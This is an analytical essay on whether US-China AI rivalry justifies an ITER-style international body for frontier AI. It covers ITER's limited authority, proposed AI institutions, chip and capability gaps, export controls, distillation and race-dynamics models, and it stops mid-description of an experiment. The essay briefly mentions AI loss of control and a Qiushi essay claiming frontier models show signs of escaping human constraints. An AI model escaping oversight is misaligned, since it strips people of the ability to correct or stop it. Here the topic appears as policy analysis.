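# Does US-China AI competition justify an international body for frontier AI modelled on ITER?

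## What does it mean to govern frontier AI on the model of ITER?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer legal questions and help to design an experiment, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Private companies build almost all frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading developers in China. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power, or compute, that few countries have enough. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Any international limits on frontier AI would therefore fall mostly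 on American and Chinese companies.

Advocates of an international body want it to prevent three sorts of harm. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and people fail to notice or cannot stop it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is hard to build systems that behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, and that the temptation to use AI where an accident would be serious grows as the systems improve. The second is misuse, such as using a model to make a chemical weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. The third is conflict between states. A government that expects its rival's AI to bring military or economic dominance has a reason to hurry, and perhaps to sabotage the rival's work.

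These harms cross borders, so a country can regulate its own companies strictly and still suffer from a model built elsewhere. Ho and colleagues see this as a basic reason to act internationally. That reason would hold even if the United States and China were close allies. Their rivalry adds a motive for leaving AI unregulated, because each government worries that strict rules at home will help the other side.

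ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a gas so hot that hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. According to ITER's *In a Few Lines*, the machine should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it will not generate electricity. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States concluded the founding agreement in 2006. Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members bear 9.1 per cent each. Members contribute about nine-tenths of the project's value as finished parts, systems and buildings instead of money. They all share the experimental results.

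### Where ITER's authority ends

The treaty behind ITER, which appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), requires the ITER Organization to build, run and eventually shut down the reactor, encourage the members' laboratories to use it, and promote public understanding of fusion. Its Director-General's only duty towards the members' own fusion programmes is to "promote collaboration" among them. None of these duties includes the power to inspect, license or slow down those programmes, so a member can build a rival reactor at home without ITER's permission.

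The ITER Council, where every member has a seat, holds the closest thing ITER has to a control power. It can propose fusion equipment for international export-control lists, and it sets a policy on peaceful use and non-proliferation. Both require a unanimous vote, so a single member can block either one.

ITER is itself subject to regulation. It describes its organization as the "nuclear operator" of the facility, and like any nuclear operator in France it must follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. France granted the licence in 2012.

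A regulator, unlike ITER, has authority over things that other people build. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Maas and Villalobos's review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for AI into seven models. It puts the IAEA under the enforcement of standards or restrictions, and ITER under joint research, next to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

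The phrase "a regulatory body modelled on ITER" combines two different institutions. Someone who uses it may want American and Chinese scientists to work in one laboratory, or may want inspectors in American and Chinese data centres. ITER is a precedent only for the shared laboratory.

### What the phrase could mean

Ho and colleagues, who work at AI companies and universities, list eight functions that an international AI institution might perform, from safety research to controlling chips. They group these functions into four possible institutions.

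| Proposed institution | What it would do | Precedents that Ho and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about the risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states to apply them, possibly monitor compliance | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization, Financial Action Task Force |
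| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | CERN, ITER |

The same paper mentions ITER once, beside the AI Safety Project. It also rates whether each function would help to manage geopolitical risks, including those from the rivalry between the United States and China. Safety research gets a "no", joint development of frontier AI a "maybe", and both monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips a "yes". These ratings are the judgement of eleven people in 2023. If they are right, the institution that most resembles ITER is the wrong one for anybody whose main worry is the rivalry.

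We can set aside the commission here, because a panel that writes reports is not what people who invoke ITER have in mind. The United Nations has also set up something close to it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that all 193 member states met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and that they had a first report from a UN scientific panel. That leaves four readings of the phrase.

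The most literal way to apply the ITER model is a joint project to build frontier AI. States would pool money for a large computing cluster, as they did for the reactor, and train models there together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes such a project, often called a "CERN for AI", and adds that it could halt before its next phase if a member raised a serious safety concern. The members' own companies could still continue their work during a halt unless a separate rule stopped them. A joint project also doesn't have to include both the US and China. The partnership in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* would consist of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that want their own frontier models, and it would add a competitor to the field.

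Ho and colleagues link ITER to a joint project that does only safety research. Such an institute would have its own compute and engineers, and would study the leading companies' models by agreement with them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also reports interest in safety research "akin to CERN or ITER", but warns that companies might then do less safety research themselves. Chatham House, a London policy institute, expects that such an institute would not control the most capable systems and would depend on what companies chose to tell it. Companies have reason to be guarded, since a visiting researcher with deep access could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

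A regulator with inspectors would not build AI itself. Ho and colleagues describe monitoring arrangements that vary in intrusiveness. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive version, an organization checks whether each country has adopted and enforces the right rules, as in civil aviation. In the most intrusive, inspectors would visit large data centres, roughly as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree. Recent political appeals lean towards this kind of institution. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

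In the most ambitious reading, the joint project would also be the only lawful developer of frontier AI. Maas and Villalobos trace this idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have held a monopoly over nuclear activities. The best-known AI version is the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would run the world's only advanced AI facility while a moratorium stopped everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of compute. The facility might resemble ITER, but the moratorium would not, because it would need a full regulatory apparatus to enforce it.

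### The argument for such a body

The case for an international body usually runs as follows.

1. Competition between the United States and China leads companies and governments to put less time and money into safety than they otherwise would.
2. Neither state will slow down alone, because each expects the other to carry on.
3. A common body could remove this pressure by bringing both states under one arrangement.
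4. ITER shows that rival powers can found and run a common body for an expensive, advanced technology.

Therefore the competition justifies an international body for frontier AI, on the model of ITER.

The most direct evidence that competition cuts into safety would be cases in which a company shortened its safety tests because a competitor was about to release a model, or a government dropped a rule and cited its rival as the reason. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. Mathematical models of races can show when cutting corners is advantageous, but only under the models' assumptions. The kind of competition matters too. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that "arms race" is the wrong label for AI competition in general, though some see arms-race dynamics in military uses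 of AI.

Sastry and colleagues think that if one company, or the companies of one region, paused, competitors might not follow. Past pauses, and what competitors did during them, offer evidence on whether a state would refuse to slow down alone.

It is harder to find out whether a common body would relieve the pressure, because nobody has built one. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen prominent international arrangements for AI. These were declarations, guidelines, summits, a treaty, the European Union's AI Act and an organization that China has proposed. None was a joint laboratory or an international inspectorate. The evidence therefore has to come from other technologies, above all nuclear energy, and from reasoning about incentives. Sastry and colleagues reason that two states could raise their contributions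 to a joint project in steps, each matching the other, and that the more a state had contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size.

ITER's record is the test of whether rivals can run a project together. The relevant questions are whether disputes among the members stopped the work, how much dividing the work among them added to the project's cost and schedule, and whether they shared knowledge they would have preferred to keep to themselves.

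Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the conclusion follows only if "common body" means the same thing throughout the argument. ITER can show that rivals are able to share a laboratory, but if relieving the pressure requires a regulator, the argument needs a different example.

### The argument against it

Opponents start from the same rivalry.

1. Frontier AI promises military and commercial advantage soon, and fusion does not, so rivals have much less reason to share it.
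2. A state that accepts limits on frontier AI cannot reliably check that its rival keeps to them.
3. If the rival cheats or stays outside, the state that kept its word loses the lead.
4. ITER does not limit or inspect its members' own programmes, so it cannot show that rivals would accept limits.
5. A body strong enough to hold both states to limits would itself be dangerous.

Therefore the competition does not justify such a body, and may be a reason to stay out of one.

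The claims about cheating and the lost lead together make up the race-dynamics objection, the objection that one side cannot accept limits because the other would use the time to get ahead. Much of this is compatible with the case for a body, since a person can believe both that competition makes AI less safe and that it would wreck any agreement. Supporters and opponents of a body disagree about whether it could remove the competitive pressure before that pressure broke it up.

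We can judge whether AI is too valuable to share by comparing what ITER's members handed over with what AI developers guard most closely, and by looking at how the US and Chinese governments respond to offers of a common arrangement. The evidence so far is mixed. The United States rejects global controls while China is open to oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks.

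Whether a state could catch another cheating is partly an engineering question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals rely on tools that are not ready, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that constraints on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Trials of the tools and estimates of how large a training run a state could hide would help settle the question. How much a state would gain by cheating undetected depends on the gap between the two countries in AI and how quickly a hidden project could change it.

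The treaty text confirms that ITER does not limit its members' programmes. It does not show whether years of shared work on a reactor make states more willing to accept limits later. Showing that would require a historical case in which cooperation on a project led to inspection.

Sastry and colleagues see real benefits in a joint project, but warn that a strong body could be among the most radical expansions of international power in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could end up with a monopoly on the technology. The evidence on this danger is in the details of each design: who votes, who holds the model weights, and who can remove the people in charge.

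## How close is the AI competition between the United States and China?

At the end of 2026, American companies have the most capable models, and Chinese companies trail them by some months. The gap in computing power is far wider. China is strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model, then measures how long Chinese developers take to match American scores. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

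DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released more than seven months earlier, in April, scored 146.8. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may have caught up with o3, or may have been more than 2.2 points behind.

That comparison stops at the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the countries was probably not much wider. The gap may soon grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

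Estimates of China's lag in months are imprecise. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models every few weeks or months, and that a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. Counting from the American model that scored just above the Chinese one understates the lag, and counting from the one just below overstates it. The blogger prefers to draw a smooth curve through each country's results and measure the distance between the curves.

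Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage, which is harder to use. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in the spring of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Both of the later reports called their figure a record low, although Stanford had already published a smaller one, so the three figures cannot all measure the same thing. A small percentage can also correspond to a long delay. Two models that answer nearly every question on a test correctly will have similar scores even if one came out a year later.

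### Computing power and chips

Analysts usually count compute in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its top speed divided by the H100's. This makes different chips comparable but ignores their memory and software, which also affect how much useful work they do.

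The best-documented Chinese site is a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, built by Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite photographs. They measured the cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of those seemed to be running, judging partly by water vapour and the blur of moving fans. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and installation.

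Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is small beside Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They put Horinger at about 7 per cent of its size. A late-November update to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the American site 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would make Horinger between 5 and 6 per cent of its size. Horinger should grow, but only to about 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

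Comparing one site in each country can't show how far apart the countries are. The national shares of compute in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* imply an American lead of five to one, much smaller than Colossus 2's lead over Horinger. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, which photographs of sites in China don't show. However, Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

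Chip production explains much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that Huawei's chips will be far slower.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Top speed of a leading chip (thousand trillion operations a second, at low precision) | 2 | 13.5 |
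| Memory speed of that chip (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Likely price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent even at the top of the estimated range. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes the gap as roughly 25-fold. These figures compare companies rather than countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and other Chinese firms also make chips, but they are still a fair guide to how much compute China can produce for itself.

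Epoch AI estimated Huawei's total by adding up its supplies of high-bandwidth memory, because a shortage of this memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips would use foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei partly makes up for its slower chips by wiring more of them together, and it may already equal Nvidia on memory speed per dollar.

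Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's much smaller supply of compute would suggest. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think Chinese firms have found a more efficient way of working, while American firms spend heavily on compute to get the best possible performance. But eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes some Chinese technology leaders playing down the chance of overtaking the United States. China also benefits from American chips and the output of American models, and the US government is trying to cut off both.

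### The American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened the rules in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would instead review them case by case. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the limits on processing and memory speed, which exclude Nvidia's newer and much faster chips.

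Sales to China also may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to American customers, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 if 85 per cent of those went to Americans. That is close to Huawei's entire output for 2026, measured in H100-equivalents.

China has bought far fewer chips, partly because its own government has held them back. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not allowed them to be imported in bulk, according to *Nvidia stops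 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

In the same week, the United States closed a gap in its controls that had let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rent them over the internet from data centres in third countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

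The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller anywhere in the world needs an American licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Large" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The limit also applies when operators spread the work over several linked sites.

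Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally removed an earlier, unenforced control on exporting model weights. American policy now concentrates on chips, which are easier to track than model weights.

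### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer puts difficult questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the good answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. The report, by Reuters, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, and finds that distillation has moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use.

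The American government treats distillation as a way around its chip controls. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). American officials had warned Chinese regulators in July that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and that it was open to acting against real theft, but it made no specific commitments.

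Distillation is legal and common outside China too. The clearer complaint is that it may breach contracts, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this. Distillation can help a developer stay close to the leaders, but it is a poor way to overtake them because, as the Shanghai researchers acknowledged, a developer who relies on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

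Technology also flows from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a report by two Republican House committee chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, also describes growing adoption and adds that Chinese chips have begun to run some of the popular models. These sources give examples and impressions but no market share. Adoption is the hardest of the four measures to count because a company can download an open-weight model once and serve millions of customers with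 it without telling anyone.

### A race towards what?

How much a seven-month lead matters depends on what the United States and China are competing for. Some people think they are in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at almost everything. If whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage, a seven-month lead could decide the outcome. But the two countries may mainly be competing to put AI to use in factories, offices and armies. That competition has no end point, and being seven months behind in it is a commercial handicap.

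There is decent evidence that the American government cares about the frontier itself. Morrison Foerster describes the export controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to compute for frontier models. Official language has also changed. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as one about "American Super Intelligence Technology", though that wording is weak evidence because the announcement applies the term to ordinary AI chips and servers.

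Beijing's aims are harder to establish. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on this danger to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence that people close to the Party leadership take superintelligence seriously. It presents superintelligence as a danger, but a government could fear superintelligence and still want to have it before its rivals do.

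Beijing's actions fit better with the view that it puts applications first. The official documents in the Reuters review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough to use throughout Chinese manufacturing. The chips in Hong Kong are stronger evidence. They amount to about seven times the compute at Horinger, and a government racing to build superintelligence would surely have let them in. Beijing kept them out to protect its own chip industry, although Chinese companies wanted more compute. That decision could also reflect patience, since a state that expects a long contest might accept a slower year to stop depending on its rival.

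Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, is the best-known critic of the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence China is doing so, and that talk of a race may help to create one. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk can do harm even if nobody is seriously racing. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports his view of Beijing's priorities, though the Qiushi essay makes it harder to argue that only Americans are preoccupied with superintelligence.

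If Beijing mainly wants cheap AI in wide use, a limit set by an international body on the largest training runs would hurt China less than many Americans assume, and Beijing would object more to limits on the smaller models that Chinese factories need.

### The companies' own race

In 2025, the leading American AI companies had more reason to worry about losing their lead to one another than to a Chinese company. According to Epoch AI's list, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. All four models scored between about 150 and 154, while DeepSeek's December model scored under 145.

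An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the competitive pressure in place unless each government also bound its own companies. Inspectors would also find it hard to separate one company's work from another's when rivals share a data centre. Epoch AI, for example, lists two competitors, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business, as users of Colossus 2.

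## Does the competition make frontier AI more dangerous?

Competition probably makes frontier AI more dangerous. Most of the theory supports this, and people inside the leading companies describe strong pressure to hurry. But nobody has measured the size of the effect, and much of the pressure comes from American companies competing with one another.

### A simple model of a race

Later studies of AI races often build on a model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

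A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. After the leader chooses its safety level s, the follower has two options.

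- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects to receive (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins the race and expects to receive almost s − D.

The follower accepts defeat as long as s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants its AI to succeed, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain the follower's reasoning in words rather than algebra.

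With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.5, and the chance falls to 50 per cent.

| Chance of disaster | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Lead of 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

In the American debate about China, people who favour chip controls can point out that a bigger lead reduces the risk, and people who favour better relations can point out that lower enmity does too. But the leader's safety depends on the ratio of the two, so a policy that improves one and worsens the other could raise or lower the risk. For example, if new chip controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 58 per cent.

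Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging into joint projects. If working together does make rivals mind less about losing, that would be a reason to want a body like ITER for AI, even one without inspectors.

Every team in the model has the same enmity, e, but in the derivation above e affects only the follower's decision. With China behind and the United States determined to keep its lead, the risk would depend on how much Beijing minds coming second. If Beijing mainly wants cheap AI in its factories, it may not mind much, and the United States could be careful without losing its lead.

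Nobody can measure D or e for real countries, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single race with a single winner, and each team chooses its safety level only once.

### When it is safer not to know

The paper's best-known result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, in which teams know no one's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

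With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk when neither team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know both. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but the summary at the start of the paper, that more knowledge means more danger, is too simple. With e and µ both at 0.4, the risks are 50, 81 and 67 per cent, so two teams that know only their own capability would be safer if they could also see each other's.

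An inspectorate would have to find out what each side can do, and it might share some of what it learned. Without an agreement to slow down, that sharing could make the race worse.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model. A higher score now improves a team's odds of winning, rather than guaranteeing that the top scorer wins, and a parameter called "decisiveness" sets how much it helps. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state very little, so both states stay careful. In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the model gives the same D/e formula for the leader as before. In their model, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. They expect a race to be more decisive when the remaining steps are well understood, as they were late in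 the development of the atomic bomb.

Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version probably fits AI better than the original, since a company can lose control of a model during testing, long before anyone wins the race.

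### What later models add

A longer lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind usually waits, because using the technology early would gain it little. A state that is fairly close behind and very hostile to the leader may use it early, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

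China's AI models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so China looks more like a capable follower than a hopeless one. If this model of competition is right and relations are bad enough, chip controls that keep China a few months behind but still in the race could create the most dangerous situation.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. If states are holding back a technology because it is too dangerous, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to use it, and the extra use can cancel out the gain in safety. This is an objection to an ITER-like institute for safety research, although a weaker one where companies would release the technology anyway.

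In all these models the rivals find it hard to stop racing. Journalists often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that description. It argues that racing is against a state's own interest, because it is so dangerous and so likely to make the other side race too.

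*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when each view is right. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. The alternative to racing is pacing, or deliberately slowing development without necessarily stopping it.

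- When the risk of disaster is low, both companies race.
- When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can keep to pacing out of self-interest.
- When it is in between, either can last. A company that expects its rival to race will race, and one that expects restraint will hold back.

An international body would be most useful in the middle case. It would only need to give each side good reason to expect the other to slow down, without forcing either to do so. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies that maximize profit, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

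They also found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. This differs from the finding that knowledge can be dangerous because the two models make different assumptions. In *Racing to the precipice*, the teams choose once and cannot react to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only makes a team more reckless. When rivals can respond to each other over time, each needs to see what the other is doing before trusting it. Inspectors could therefore be essential to an agreement but do harm without one. Racing makes inspection harder because it encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

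Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that as more companies enter, the industry shifts more resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. They do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part at least gives them a chance of winning.

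### How much difference could a common rule make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. It models three companies advancing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one rule bound all three to the pace that was best for them as a group, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

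The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a published scenario, so the totals are only illustrations. The comparisons between policies are more useful, though they also depend on the assumptions. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway. Safety spending reduces the risk less than a limit on speed does. If every company raised the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent. Gan expects little change in speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

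If Gan is right, an international regulator that only set safety standards would leave most of the danger in place, and one that limited speed would be far more effective but far harder to negotiate.

Gan's model also contains an argument for a joint project. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. ITER's members share their experimental results in much the same way. But Gan points out that AI companies publish late, keep some of their research private, and worry that foreign rivals will read what they publish.

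### An experiment with people

These models assume that the competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by pairing 338 participants and having them choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each round.

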